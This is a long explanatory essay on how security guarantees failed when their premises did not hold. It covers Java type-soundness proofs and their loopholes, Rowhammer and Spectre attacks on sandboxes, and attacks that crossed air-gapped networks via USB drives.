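Drossopoulou and Eisenbach set out to prove in *Java is Type Safe — Probably* that Java's type system was sound. They wrote exact rules for type checking and running programs in a simplified version of Java, then proved that each step of a running program preserves the types, which is an invariant like the one in the proof of binary search. A well-typed expression therefore has only three possible outcomes: it runs forever, it stops with an exception (an error that the JVM detects and reports), or it produces a value compatible with the type that the checker assigned to it. Exceptions are included because Java can check some operations, such as storing an object in an array, only while the program runs.

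The simplified language had classes, interfaces, arrays and null, the value that stands for "no object". Drossopoulou and Eisenbach listed what they had not yet covered, including constructors, concurrency, packages, separate compilation and the keywords that make parts of a class private. Their theorem therefore supported the claim that data keep their types, but not the claim that private data stay private. They had reasons for the "probably" in their title. The language Eiffel had been in use for about five years before anyone discovered a loophole in its type system, and they warned that features that people understand well separately might interact unexpectedly.

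Their model also simplified names by allowing a program at most one definition of each class name, so the name was enough to identify the type.

### Two classes with one name

In a real JVM, several classes can have the same name. The JVM uses class loaders to load classes as it needs them, and programmers can write their own loaders. A browser gives each applet a separate loader, so that two applets can each have a class called Account without interfering with each other. The JVM's specification therefore identified a type by both the name of the class and the loader that had created it.

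*Java is not type-safe* (Saraswat, August 1997) demonstrated that the JVM did not apply this definition consistently. When the JVM linked one class to another, it compared only their names. If two loaders shared some classes but not others, an object of one class could reach code written for a different class of the same name. The JVM would then look for the object's fields in the wrong places. In Saraswat's tests of Sun's software, a program read and changed a private field, read memory outside the object, and crashed the JVM. The specification had described the match between a variable's value and its type as "guaranteed by the design of the Java language".

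The false premise was that a class's name identifies its type. Drossopoulou and Eisenbach's theorem still held, because it concerned only programs in which this is true. The JVM's check on explicit conversions of an object from one type to another also still worked, because it compared the loaders as well as the names. This check blocked a related attack that had apparently worked on earlier versions of the JVM.

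Browsers were probably safe too. Saraswat found a condition on class loaders that rules out the confusion, and thought that Sun's own browser, HotJava, might satisfy it. It would do so only if the classes shared by all applets referred only to one another, which someone would have to recheck whenever Sun added a shared class. Liang and Bracha, writing for Sun, argued more simply in *Dynamic Class Loading in the Java Virtual Machine* (1998) that the flaw posed no immediate security risk because applets were not allowed to create class loaders. Programmers who wrote loaders for their own software could still break type safety by accident.

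Liang and Bracha also described Sun's repair, which appeared in version 1.2 of its Java software. The repaired JVM records constraints, for example that "Account" must refer to the same class in both loaders. Whenever it loads a class or adds a constraint, it checks that the loaded classes satisfy all the constraints so far. If they don't, the operation fails with an error before the program can use the object as the wrong type. A more obvious solution was to load the disputed class through both loaders and compare the results, but this would have meant loading some classes before a program needed them. Java saves time and memory by waiting until then, and Sun wanted to keep this feature.

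This repair was incomplete. In *Type safety in the JVM*, Coglio and Goldberg (2001) reported more errors of the same kind, which they had found while writing a mathematical specification of the verifier. The verifier still worked mainly with names, and Sun's constraints did not cover every case where it assumed a name had its usual meaning. For example, it assumed that "java.lang.String" referred to Java's standard text class. In several of their tests, the JVM read the decimal number 123.456 as the whole number 1,123,477,881, because the same 32 bits can represent either. Version 1.3 fixed some of these errors indirectly, by restricting access to the system's own packages.

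Coglio and Goldberg could not say whether the specification or the software was at fault, because the specification was in ordinary English and some of the errors were consistent with a reasonable reading of it. They also write that they often find such flaws while building a model, before they try to prove anything about it. Formal work can therefore be useful even if the proof is never finished.

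Saraswat blamed the original mistake on "naive reasoning by the language designers" in a mailing-list message of December 2002, *Re: failures*. The computer scientist Martín Abadi had just given the list another example, in which the verifier mishandled a combination of two features and let programs use an object before it had been set up. Abadi noted that each feature was delicate even on its own, so this error is harder to blame on naivety.

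### Memory that changes by itself

By 2003, researchers had extended the soundness proofs to more of Java, and computers had checked some of them. *Using Memory Errors to Attack a Virtual Machine* (Govindavajhala and Appel, 2003) pointed out that all these proofs assumed that the computer faithfully executes its instructions. This implies that when a program reads from memory, it gets back what it last wrote there. Real memory occasionally fails to do this, for instance when a cosmic ray flips a bit, changing a 0 to a 1 or the reverse.

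The verifier can't detect such a change because it inspects a program only once, before the program runs. The Therac-25's check for edited prescriptions also missed later changes.

Govindavajhala and Appel wrote a program that passed every type check but could exploit almost any error in its data. On IBM's JVM, about 70 percent of the possible single-bit errors in the program's data space would have let it take complete control of the JVM. They then flipped random bits anywhere in the computer's memory, including parts the program could not use. The program took control in 998 of 3,032 trials (33 percent) on IBM's JVM and 112 of 292 (38 percent) on Sun's. They also heated the memory chips to cause real errors. In about 15 attempts on IBM's JVM, the program succeeded at roughly the 71 percent rate they had predicted.

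Errors are much less dangerous to software that nobody has designed to exploit them. Govindavajhala and Appel cite an earlier study in which an error in the code of an SSH program would compromise its security with a probability of about 0.1 percent. The two figures concern different parts of memory, so the comparison is rough, but the reason for the gap is clear enough. The probability of a successful attack is

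> P(a memory error occurs) × P(the attacker gains control, given the error).

The hardware and its surroundings determine the first factor, but an attacker who supplies the program can raise the second. An estimate of the second factor based on ordinary programs would have been hundreds of times too low.

The first factor was small on a desktop computer, where Govindavajhala and Appel thought an attacker would have to wait several months for a natural error. They worried more about devices such as smart cards, because the person holding the card may be the attacker and can try to cause errors.

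The failed premise was about hardware, so no change to Java's type rules would have repaired it. The soundness proofs remained valid for any machine whose memory works. Microsoft's .NET, which also relied on type checking for protection, had the same vulnerability. The best defense was memory with error correction, which stores 8 extra bits for every 64 and can detect any error of one or two bits. Many computers did not have such memory. Govindavajhala and Appel estimated that it would add about 3 percent to the cost of a personal computer, probably more than the profit margin of the company that assembled it.

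Error correction may miss errors of three or more bits, and it may not protect data traveling between the memory and the processor. Govindavajhala and Appel therefore recommended that the system also log errors and, if several occurred within a short time, shut down or stop running untrusted programs. This precaution makes sense only to someone who accepts that the guarantee could fail. The case for it grew stronger when researchers later caused bit flips with software alone and extracted secrets through speculative execution, in which a processor runs instructions before it knows whether they are needed.

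### Null and the unknown type

In 2004, Java 5 introduced generics, which let programmers declare a "list of integers" where earlier versions had only a "list". It also introduced wildcards, which stand for an unknown type, as in "a list of some kind of number". *Java and Scala's Type Systems are Unsound* (Amin and Tate, 2016) showed that with these features a program could pass the type checker and still treat a value of any type as a value of any other. In the paper's example, a variable that should hold text receives a whole number. The language Scala, also released in 2004, had a closely related flaw. Someone had reported it in 2008, but the developers had put off fixing it.

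The flaw came from plausible reasoning about constraints. A programmer can write a class that takes two types, A and B, and requires B to be a kind of A. Nobody can create an object of this class unless the requirement is met. So when a variable of this class has a wildcard in place of B, the type checker infers that a suitable type exists and relies on that inference to check the rest of the program.

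This would be valid if the variable always held an object. But a Java variable can also hold null, which counts as a value of every class without having to be created. The variable then provides no evidence that a suitable type exists, and the checker may accept that integers are a kind of text. The false premise was that if a type has a value, its constraints must be satisfied.

Researchers had proved versions of Java sound many times without discovering this. The early proofs, including Drossopoulou and Eisenbach's, covered null but came before generics. To keep later proofs manageable, researchers reduced the language to a small core called Featherweight Java, which left out null. The core would have remained sound with null, and so would its first extension, which added generics. Null threatened soundness once wildcards were added, but the extension that modeled wildcards also left out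 null. In 2016, still no formal model of Java included both null and generics.

Tate explained to a commenter in *Java is Unsound*, an account for working programmers, that "all the proofs were correct, but they failed to model Java correctly". A computer proof checker would not have helped, since it can confirm the reasoning about a model but cannot detect that the model lacks null. Amin and Tate found the flaw by examining a soundness proof for a core version of Scala and looking for a step that would fail if null were added.

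Amin and Tate suggest that anyone who publishes a simplified model should also list the missing features most likely to invalidate the result, much as experimenters list threats to the validity of their findings. Null would have been an obvious candidate, because Java has it and the model omitted it. They acknowledge that this may be hindsight. Making such a list would have taken the earlier researchers more work, with no sign at the time that it would be useful.

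### What the run-time checks prevented

When Amin and Tate ran their Java program, it stopped with an exception before it could misuse any memory. Sun wanted new programs to work with older ones, so the compiler removes generic types, and the JVM treats a list of text as just a list. To make up for this, the compiler inserts checks, for example that an item taken from a list of text really is text. One of these checks caught the whole number and stopped the program. Scala runs on the same JVM, and the Scala example ended with the same exception.

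Amin and Tate therefore did not show that the JVM was unsound, though they thought the flaw they found might cause problems there indirectly. The argument for running applets also still held, because a browser receives compiled code and relies on its own verifier, not on the compiler that produced the code.

Tate attributes this to luck. If Sun had built generics into the JVM, or had not cared about older programs, the checks would not have existed, and he could have used the flaw to access raw memory. The checks had the same effect as the independent circuits on the Therac-20, but Sun had added them for compatibility.

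Some compilers rejected the first example, but only by accident, because of the order in which they considered the type requirements. Amin and Tate had a second example that those compilers accepted. No compiler can get every case right, because type checking for Java is undecidable.

### The guarantee today

Java's type checker alone does not guarantee that a variable declared as text will hold text. The compiler and the JVM together guarantee only that a program with such an error will stop with an exception instead of corrupting memory, assuming a correct verifier and working hardware.

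The gap in the type checker seems to matter little in everyday programming. In *Wildcards Need Witness Protection*, Bierhoff (2022) designed a core language that avoids the problem and proved the language sound, then used the same approach to search a huge collection of Java code for places where the flaw might arise. The search produced one false alarm and no real cases, which is good evidence that programmers do not run into the flaw by accident, though it is not evidence about people who look for it on purpose. Tate argues that those people are the ones who matter, since soundness is a security guarantee. Java relies on the inserted checks to protect against them.

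In 2016 the Java team planned to adopt one of several repairs that Amin and Tate had discussed with it. The Scala team had meanwhile found more similar flaws and decided to rely on the JVM to catch them for the time being. OpenJDK, the project that develops Java's standard compiler, still lists an unresolved question about the kind of type that Amin and Tate used. The compiler accepts some wildcard types that Java's specification rules out, and the question is whether this violates assumptions that the type checker depends on. Compilers also still disagree about wildcards. In October 2025 a developer wrote in an OpenJDK mailing list discussion, *resolving several ivars to the same capture?*, that the standard compiler had gone back and forth on one such rule because of an open issue in the specification, and had perhaps settled on a slightly different answer from Eclipse's compiler.

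## Software sandboxes and the hardware beneath them, 2014 to the present

Java applets have disappeared from the web, but browsers still run strangers' code, because most web pages include JavaScript programs. Cloud companies run software for many unrelated customers on the same physical computer. Browsers and cloud companies both rely on sandboxes, environments meant to limit what untrusted software can read, change or reach. Two discoveries about ordinary hardware, Rowhammer in 2014 and Spectre in 2018, showed that a program could get past these limits without breaking any rule that the sandbox enforced.

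### Two ways to keep programs apart

Browsers relied largely on the programming language. A JavaScript program cannot name a memory address, and every use of a list goes through a bounds check. If a program asks for entry 5,000 of a ten-entry list, the check blocks the access. As with Java, this allowed programs from different sources to share one process (a running program with its own region of memory).

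Cloud providers usually give each customer a virtual machine, which behaves like a complete computer but shares its hardware with other virtual machines. The software that manages them assigns each one its own memory, and the processor blocks each one from accessing the rest.

The argument for either method is that every access goes through a check. But it also depends on two premises about the hardware: that memory changes only when a program writes to it, and that a program gets no information from an access the check blocks.

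### Rowhammer

A computer's main memory stores each bit as an electric charge in a cell. The charge leaks, so the computer refreshes every cell many times a second. The cells lie in rows, and each time the computer opens a row to read it, the rows on either side lose a little charge. Kim, Daly and colleagues (2016), in *RowHammer*, summarize their 2014 discovery that a program can flip bits in a neighboring row just by reading one row often enough between refreshes.

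The 2014 paper "Flipping Bits in Memory Without Accessing Them" showed that repeatedly opening one row of a memory chip could corrupt data in nearby rows. These errors occurred in 110 of 129 memory modules made between 2008 and 2014, including every module from 2012 and 2013. Some cells failed after the row next to them had been opened 139,000 times. The errors were also repeatable, with more than 70 percent of the faulty cells failing in all ten rounds of a test. Manufacturers could easily have missed the problem, because a test for all such errors could take days or weeks.

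In the 2003 experiment on Java, an attacker had to wait for a memory error or heat the chips to cause one, but with Rowhammer, an attacker could cause the errors using software alone.

Seaborn and Dullien (2015), writing for Google's security research team, used Rowhammer to escape from Native Client, a Google sandbox for running compiled programs in a browser. *Flip Feng Shui* (Razavi, Gras and colleagues, 2016) showed that one virtual machine could change data in another on the same computer. On their own test machines, the researchers used this to log in to the victim and to make it accept tampered software. The controlling software and the processor restrict where each virtual machine can write, but a disturbance error changes memory without a write to it. The researchers advised cloud providers to turn off a memory-saving feature that the attack needed, and the Dutch National Cyber Security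 Centre warned the affected software makers before publication.

Kim and colleagues concluded that system software cannot isolate one program or virtual machine from another by itself. It also needs memory that works.

### Repairing the memory

Kim and colleagues proposed a repair that relies on chance. Whenever the computer closes a row, it refreshes one of the two neighbors with a probability of, say, 1 in 1,000. Each neighbor then has a 1 in 2,000 chance of a refresh each time, so the probability that it gets none during 139,000 openings is

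> (1 − 1/2,000)^139,000,

which is less than 10⁻³⁰. They put the failure rate at 9.4 × 10⁻¹⁴ errors per year under the worst conditions, for an average slowdown of 0.2 percent.

Any such figure depends on how many openings a cell can withstand. If cells failed after 10,000 openings, the formula would give about 0.7 percent. Engineers could compensate by refreshing more often, but they would need to know the new limit, which changes as cells shrink. *JENGA* (2026) explains that smaller cells hold less charge and interfere with each other more. The physics is also not fully settled. *Demystifying DRAM Read Disturbance* (Mutlu, 2026) reports that existing physical models did not explain all the major experimental findings, and offers simulations that fit the findings better.

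Manufacturers instead built in counters that track accesses to a small number of rows and refresh their neighbors when the count gets high. Researchers repeatedly found access patterns that these counters missed. The newer DDR5 memory seemed more resistant until Meyer, Jattke and colleagues (2026)
worked out how its hidden defenses operated and got past them, as described in *Phoenix*. According to SecurityWeek's *Rowhammer Attack Demonstrated Against DDR5*, the attack worked on 15 devices from SK Hynix, the largest maker of such memory, and could take full control of a computer in less than two minutes.

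Error correction, the best defense available in 2003, has not held up well against deliberate attacks. Kim and colleagues had already found up to four errors close together, more than simple schemes can handle. The Phoenix team said it had proved that the error correction inside DDR5 chips does not stop Rowhammer (The Hacker News, *RowHammer Attack*, 2025). Nvidia had recommended error correction against Rowhammer on its graphics processors for a year (Amir, *Another Rowhammer attack has been detected*, 2026) before an attack called GPUThor defeated it on a workstation model and took control of the host computer (The Hacker News, *New GPUThor Rowhammer Defeats ECC on NVIDIA RTX A6000*, 2026).

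Google's *Supporting Rowhammer research to protect the DRAM ecosystem* explains that designers never intended current error correction as a security measure. An engineer who expects random errors can treat several in one place as very unlikely, but an attacker may be able to produce them on purpose. Google considers current defenses insufficient, though they make attacks harder. It favors a new standard under which memory counts how often each row is opened, so that no pattern escapes the count, but DDR5 computers in use at the time did not support it. *JENGA* is about exploiting such counters to make a computer's response times unpredictable, a problem for machines that must react by a deadline.

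There is much less evidence of harm outside laboratories. When AMD slowed down DDR5 memory in October 2026 to protect against Rowhammer, there had been no real incidents, according to Antipov (2026), in *Безопасность за чужой счёт. AMD замедлила DDR5 ради защиты от гипотетической атаки*. But ordinary users had already noticed the loss of speed.

### Spectre

A processor can often carry out hundreds of instructions in the time it takes to fetch data from main memory. If a bounds check has to wait for data, the processor guesses the outcome and carries on, which engineers call speculative execution. If it guessed wrong, it discards the results and goes back. *Spectre Attacks* (2018) notes that people had assumed wrong guesses had no security implications, because the processor restores the program's state.

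Instructions that the processor later discards can still change what is in the cache, a small, fast store of recently used data. Cached data arrives sooner, so a program that can measure time may be able to work out what the discarded instructions read. The program with the ten-entry list may therefore learn what was stored where entry 5,000 would be, even though it never receives that entry and the rules of its language have held.

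This is a side channel, a way for information to leak through effects that the model does not describe. The proofs of type safety for Java did not model caches or clocks. They remained valid for the values that a program can obtain by following the rules of its language, but the argument for keeping secrets in shared memory also assumed that a program could not obtain values any other way. The seL4 developers list a similar gap in their proof about secrets.

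Rowhammer lets an attacker change data directly, whereas Spectre only lets an attacker read it, because the processor undoes every visible effect of a wrong prediction.

### Why these leaks are not ordinary bugs

In *Spectre is here to stay* (2019), McIlroy, Sevcik and three colleagues at Google argue that such leaks come from optimization itself. They had spent months attacking and defending V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript.

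They distinguish the state of the computer that a program can see, σ, from the processor's full internal state, μ, which includes the contents of the cache. A function R gives the visible state that corresponds to each internal state. Several internal states can correspond to the same visible one:

> R(μ₁) = R(μ₂) = σ.

A processor is correct if it produces the right visible results from either internal state, μ₁ or μ₂, however long it takes. Suppose the cache holds a certain item in μ₁ but not in μ₂. A program that uses the item then runs faster from μ₁, and if it has a clock, it can detect which state the processor was in. If a secret determined that state, the timing reveals something about the secret, even though every result was correct.

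A cache is useful because it makes some internal states faster than others, so a designer can't remove the timing difference without losing some of the benefit. This is a good argument that fixing individual mistakes will not end timing leaks. It doesn't show that every optimization leaks secrets, since a secret must first affect the internal state. Before 2018, people mainly worried about encryption software, because timing could reveal only data that a program was actually processing. Speculative execution put all the data in a process at risk, including data that no correct run of the program would touch.

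Browser makers first tried making clocks less precise. McIlroy and colleagues show that a program can amplify a small difference in timing until even a coarse clock can measure it. They also tested repairs in V8, where blocking speculation at every branch made a standard benchmark 2.8 times slower. Another method, which makes data useless to the program after the processor guesses wrong, slowed it by 19 percent. They sketch a proof that this method works, but only for one kind of Spectre attack and within their own model of a processor. They write that another kind, in which the processor reads an out-of-date value, "defeats everything we could think of".

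Other changes to the code can undo a repair that works. While the team was adding protections to V8, an engineer introduced an optimization that accidentally removed some of them. The protections didn't affect a program's results, so they looked unnecessary.

### Chrome's new assumption

In May 2018 Chrome's developers gave up on preventing programs in the same process from reading each other's data. Chromium's *Post-Spectre Threat Model Re-Think* (2018) tells them to assume that any active code can read everything in its process. Their solution was Site Isolation, which gives each website its own process, so other sites' data is generally not there to read. Google (2018) described the threat from Spectre as significantly reduced but not eliminated, and planned to restore precise clocks on desktop computers.

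Site Isolation increased memory use by about 10 percent on desktop computers and by more on many phones. According to Chromium's *Process Model and Site Isolation*, desktops get full isolation, but on Android only some sites get their own process, and phones with less than about 2 GB of memory get no isolation. Different addresses within one site may also share a process.

Chrome's developers switched from trusting the language to trusting the operating system and the processor. They acknowledge this in their 2018 document, which leaves attacks between processes out of its threat model because a browser can do nothing if the platform beneath it doesn't enforce the boundary between them.

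In September 2025 a team at ETH Zurich disclosed VMScape, an attack across the boundary between a virtual machine and its host. Openwall (2025) quotes the team's finding that on every AMD Zen processor, the component that predicts which instructions a program will run next could not distinguish the virtual machine from the host. Intel's *VMSCAPE* (2025) states that existing protections can deal with the problem on Intel processors.

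In August 2026 two researchers at MIT got past protections from Intel and AMD by exploiting the short interval between when a processor clears its predictions and when it uses them. They read a Linux password file in 18 minutes, according to Bada's *Huit ans après Spectre, des chercheurs contournent encore eIBRS et Safe RET* (2026). Another team found all the major kinds of Spectre in commercial chips based on RISC-V, a newer processor design that some had thought too simple to be vulnerable. SC Media's *Spectre vulnerabilities found on commercial RISC-V chips* (2026) adds that software defenses for other processors do not carry over directly. In September, Kovacs's *New Spectre v2 Variant Exposes Intel, AMD, Arm CPUs to Data Leaks* (2026) reported an attack on the compilers that browsers use to speed up JavaScript.

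Process isolation is still useful despite these results. Data in another process is harder to reach than data in the same one, and a processor maker can strengthen the boundary between processes in ways that a browser maker can't. But the boundary's strength is uncertain, and engineers have to keep repairing it.

### A company that kept the cheaper method

Cloudflare runs small programs, called Workers, for thousands of customers inside one process, because separate processes would take longer to start. It relies on the language to keep Workers apart, and denies them precise clocks and shared memory. In 2021 Cloudflare and the Graz University of Technology showed that a Worker could still leak another's data at 120 bits an hour. Cloudflare thought this was probably too slow to matter, since the data would often change before an attacker had read it, but did not feel comfortable relying on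 that argument. It added a monitor that looks for signs of Spectre attacks and moves suspicious programs into their own process.

The 2021 paper concluded that the monitor statistically gave the same security as strict process isolation against the attacks it had evaluated, according to The Hacker News' *Cloudflare Workers Spectre Attack Leaks JWT From Co-Located Worker at 12 Bits/Second* (2026). The limit to evaluated attacks mattered because Schwarzl, Xiao and colleagues later leaked data from Cloudflare's live service at up to 12 bits per second, with 99.16 percent accuracy, as they report in *Remote-Timer-as-a-Service* (2026). At that rate, a 200-character login token would take a little over two minutes to leak, compared with more than 13 hours at the old rate.

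The monitor's designers had assumed that an attack would need many runs and would look different from ordinary programs. Neither was true of the new attack. An attacker can choose a method after the defense is in place, so a good detection rate against known attacks is weak evidence that the defense will detect the next one.

The researchers, some of whom worked at Cloudflare, attacked only their own programs and ran the tests at night, when the servers were less busy. Cloudflare found no sign that anyone had exploited the flaw in the previous three years. It called the flaw a limitation of its implementation, while the researchers blamed the detection method itself. Cloudflare has a point about timing, because the monitor moved a program only after its run had ended, and engineers can change that. But it is harder to see how they could ensure that every attack looks unusual.

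Cloudflare has since improved the monitor and used a processor feature to separate customers' data within the process. It has also added a sandbox to V8, but eSecurity Planet's *Researchers Use Remote Spectre Attack to Leak JWT From Cloudflare Worker* reports that the company cautions that this is not a complete defense against Spectre. Demand for fast sandboxes continues, and in March 2026 Cloudflare introduced Dynamic Workers in a post titled "Sandboxing AI agents, 100x faster".

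### Proofs that include speculation

Soon after the discovery of Spectre, the programmer Andy Wingo wrote in wingolog's *spectre and the end of langsec* that it had "seriously set back" language-based security, the effort to build secure systems out of programs that people can prove correct. Even if a proof showed that an untrusted component could never obtain a secret, Spectre could let the component read it. Wingo was also bothered that nobody had proved that the repairs worked. People had only observed that they seemed to work on current processors.

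Mark Miller, who had worked on Caja, a Google system for isolating programs within a web page, replied that Caja's claims about integrity still held, because untrusted code still could not change what it should not. He wrote that Caja's developers had never made strong claims about secrecy because they had no formal basis for ruling out side channels. Thomas Dullien, who had helped break the Native Client sandbox with Rowhammer, thought the post was too pessimistic but agreed that computer scientists had neglected the physics of their machines.

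Wingo saw one way forward in adding a model of the processor to the definition of the language, and researchers have since done much of this. The dissertation *Foundations for Speculative Side Channels* presents formal models that include timing and speculation, along with tools for finding leaks and for checking a sandbox's protections. *Detecting speculative leaks with compositional semantics* (2026) uses a property called speculative non-interference, which in plain words requires that

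> If two starting states differ only in their secrets, and an attacker can't tell them apart when the processor does not speculate, then the attacker can't tell them apart when the processor speculates.

The property covers only the leaks that speculation adds, so a program whose ordinary timing reveals a password can still satisfy it. The definition also depends on which kinds of speculation the model includes. Several kinds together can cause leaks that none causes alone, so the paper gives a way to combine separate models. *Triosecuris* (2026) addresses defense rather than detection, with a formally verified protection against attacks that make a processor mispredict where a program will jump next.

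Wingo was right about the proofs that existed in 2018, but the later work shows that the method can still work if researchers improve the model. The new proofs still assume that the real processor speculates only in the ways modeled. Outsiders can't easily check this assumption because manufacturers keep the details of their processors secret, as McIlroy and colleagues point out.

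## Air-gapped networks, 2010 to the present

Rowhammer and Spectre were dangerous because an attacker's program could run on the same hardware as its victim. Engineers use an air gap, meaning no network connection between a protected system and the outside, to keep an attacker's programs off the system altogether. Armies keep classified information on air-gapped networks. The Slovak security company ESET (2021) also lists pipelines, power grids, voting systems and nuclear centrifuges among the systems air gaps can help protect.

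### The claim

In its strong form, the claim is that if a computer has no connection to the outside, no remote attack can arrive. To see what the argument needs, picture each computer as a point, with a line between any two computers that have a network connection. A message moves only along the lines, so:

> If no path of lines leads from an outside computer to the protected one, no message from outside can reach the protected one.

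This is a theorem about the picture, and its proof uses an invariant, like the proof of binary search. The invariant is that a path always connects the message's current location to the outside. No path connects the protected computer to the outside, so the message can never reach it.

The theorem requires that there be no path at all, not just no direct connection to the internet. If a control computer is connected to an office computer that is connected to the internet, an attacker may be able to reach the control computer in two steps.

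The theorem applies to a real network only if the diagram shows every connection and data has no other way to travel. Diagrams have often left out connections. Data also has another way to travel wherever people carry files to the protected computers by hand, which they usually have to do to get any work done.

### Networks that were never separate

A company that runs a factory or a power grid usually has a control network, which operates the machinery, and an office network for things like email and accounts. In May 2011 Sean McGurk, who directed the cybersecurity center of the US Department of Homeland Security, told a House subcommittee that in hundreds of assessments at private companies, his department had never found a control network that was separate from the office network. The two networks had 11 direct connections on average and up to 250 in extreme cases, according to the hearing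 transcript, the House Committee on Oversight and Government Reform's *Cybersecurity* (2011).

McGurk said that the assessments were voluntary, so the companies were not a random sample. He also said that some were already dealing with an intrusion, and those companies were probably more likely than others to have unprotected connections. If the sample had been random and had included, say, 200 companies, finding none with a separate control network would have let us be 95 percent confident that fewer than about 1.5 percent of all companies had one. (If the true share were 1.5 percent, the chance of finding none in 200 would be 0.985²⁰⁰, or about 5 percent.)

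McGurk also didn't say how many of the companies had believed their networks were separate. A connection gives an attacker only an opportunity, since a firewall may guard it. His figures are still strong evidence that true separation was rare in American industry at the time, but we can infer little from them about military networks, which his department was not assessing.

The number of connections matters because an attacker needs only one. Suppose an inspector has a 99 percent chance of finding each connection, independently of the others. With 11 connections, the chance of finding them all is 0.99¹¹, or about 90 percent, but with 250 it falls to 0.99²⁵⁰, or about 8 percent. An audit therefore has to look for the actual connections instead of relying on the network diagram.

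Suppliers of control equipment used to recommend air gaps. In 2011, after researchers found security flaws in a Siemens controller, the company recommended an air gap as one way to protect it. Siemens withdrew the advice a few months later, and the director of its industrial security services said publicly that completely isolated control systems were a thing of the past.

In June 2026 the security company Sygnia published its investigation of Operation Highland, a break-in at a major organization by Velvet Ant, a group Sygnia links to China. The earliest traces dated from 2016, according to Mitchell (2026), in *Sygnia uncovers Velvet Ant breach dating back to 2016*. Muncaster (2026), in *AI Autopsy*, calls the victim's network air-gapped, but Mitchell's account does not support this. The affected part of the network had no direct connection to the internet, but the attackers reached it indirectly.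 They started from internet-connected systems, moved through the organization's other servers, and entered the protected part over internal connections. ThaiCERT's *Operation Highland Discovered* (2026) describes the same route.

The partial isolation made the repair harder. The attackers had altered the software that administrators used to log in, and most of the affected computers could not download clean copies. Sygnia had to match replacements to each machine and rehearse the recovery in a laboratory, because a mistake could have locked the defenders out.

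Sygnia had announced a similar finding in July 2025. A group it calls Fire Ant, also linked to China, had reached parts of critical infrastructure networks that people had considered isolated.

### Carrying data across a real gap

Even if a company removes every network connection, its control computers still need security updates, corrected programs from outside consultants and new production recipes from the laboratory, so someone carries the files over on a USB drive. Closing the network connections therefore tends to create a different route into those computers.

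The picture of points and lines omits this route because it shows only the connections that exist at one moment. A USB drive can pick up a file from an office computer on Monday and deliver it to a control computer on Tuesday, even though no path ever connected the two computers.

The best-known attack of this kind used Stuxnet, malware (software written to do harm) that researchers discovered in 2010. It could travel on USB drives, and it sabotaged centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz, which had no internet connection. Journalists have attributed it to the United States and Israel, but neither government has acknowledged it. McGurk told the House subcommittee that earlier concern had been about what attackers took from a network, but that Stuxnet had increased the threat because of what they left behind.

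Stuxnet was one of many attacks on air-gapped networks. *Jumping the Air Gap*, a study by ESET, compared every publicly known framework, or set of malicious programs that work together, for attacking such networks. It counted 17 over 15 years, four of which came to light in the first half of 2020. All 17 used USB drives to move data across the gap, and all attacked computers running Windows. Their purpose was espionage, though at least one could also carry out sabotage.

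Most of the frameworks let the attackers work entirely remotely. They infected an internet-connected computer and relied on someone to carry a drive from it to the isolated network. This contradicts the claim that a remote attack cannot reach such a network.

The rest apparently needed an accomplice on site, so they don't strictly contradict a claim about remote attacks, but they still concern the people who run such networks. A warning from the chief of the Indian air force in November 2026 prompted Hindustan Times' *Insider threats, network air gaps, secret rooms* (2026), which explains how insiders threaten the country's air-gapped defence networks.

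ESET's count is a minimum. Security companies learn much of what they know from reports that their products send automatically, and an isolated computer can't send any. Several of the frameworks had operated for years before anyone exposed them, and ESET knew of three only from leaked documents. An air gap makes attacks harder but also hides them from outside experts, so a lack of known attacks on a particular network is weak evidence that there have been none.

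### A classified network in Japan

The Japanese army had a closed network for classified information, and its staff used USB drives to bring in outside data. According to TechNews 科技新報's *隨身碟藏中國病毒，日本自衛隊系統遭侵入一年未察覺* (2026), which cites the newspaper Nikkei and internal army documents, staff used an infected drive on the classified system's equipment for nearly a year. They found the malware in February 2025, after someone at a regional headquarters in Itami noticed that a computer had slowed down.

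BenLurkin (2026) reposted Newsweek's summary of the Nikkei report in *Fake USB Sticks Spread China-Linked Virus in Japan's Army*. According to the report, the army received eight drives during earthquake relief work, and investigators found the same malware on six. Staff had connected the infected drives to more than 50 computers, nearly half of which handled classified data such as unit movements.

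Malware crossed a real air gap to reach this network. That does not mean anyone outside received classified data, because the data would also have had to travel back out.

The army's rules required staff to scan outside drives on receipt and during use. But in September 2026 the army announced that a member had brought in the infected drive without going through official procurement, and that nobody had checked it for viruses before using it (三村 2026, *陸自、マルウェア感染USBは隊員の持ち込みと判明*). The army could not establish where the drive had come from. When people carry drives across an air gap, everyone who handles one becomes part of the trusted base, and a guarantee that depends on them following a scanning rule would not meet the IAEA's standard for physical impossibility.

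### GoldenJackal and Ruby Jumper

Headlines about attacks on air-gapped networks sometimes overstate the evidence. The Hacker News' *GoldenJackal Target Embassies and Air-Gapped Systems Using Malware Toolsets* (2024) reports that GoldenJackal, an espionage group active since at least 2019, attacked a South Asian embassy in Belarus and a European Union government organization with two separate toolsets. In *Mind the (air) gap*, Porolli (2024) writes that ESET had observed the group deploying the newer toolset in a European government organization, and that it could reach air-gapped systems.

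CERT-EU, the European Union's computer emergency team, summarized the attacks as focused on breaching air-gapped systems. Porolli described the targets more carefully, as machines that "might not be connected to the internet". ESET's observations are good evidence of what the group wanted, especially since it acquired a second set of tools, but weaker evidence that the tools reached any particular computer that was truly air-gapped.

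The evidence is thinner for Ruby Jumper, a campaign that the security company Zscaler discovered in December 2025 and attributed to APT37, a group backed by North Korea. *APT37 Adds New Capabilities for Air-Gapped Networks* (Park, 2026) describes tools that could use removable drives to infect isolated computers and exchange commands and data with them. *APT37 combines cloud storage and USB implants to infiltrate air-gapped systems* (Paganini, 2026) reports that the group had used malware of this kind "to breach air-gapped networks".

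But Park does not name any victim with an air-gapped network. The attackers' decoy document contained an Arabic translation of a North Korean newspaper article. Park infers that the target may have been an individual interested in North Korean media, who might not own an isolated network. Park shows that APT37 had prepared to cross air gaps, but does not document a crossing.

### Heat, sound and radio

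An air gap can be defeated with something as ordinary as a USB drive, but researchers have also made isolated computers leak data through heat, sound, light, radio waves and changes in electrical power. Mordechai Guri's team at Ben-Gurion University in Israel has published a long series of such experiments. In October 2026, Ahmed reported a demonstration that used the power a computer supplies to phones and other devices plugged into it (*SPECTER Attack Uses USB Power Signals to Leak Data From Air-Gapped PCs*). SPECTER is unrelated to the processor flaw Spectre.

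In these attacks, malware on the isolated computer produces the signal on purpose, which distinguishes them from side channels like the one behind Spectre. A receiver must also be in a position to pick up the signal. The experiments refute the claim that data cannot leave an isolated computer, but they do not test the claim that no attack can reach one, because they assume that the malware is already there.

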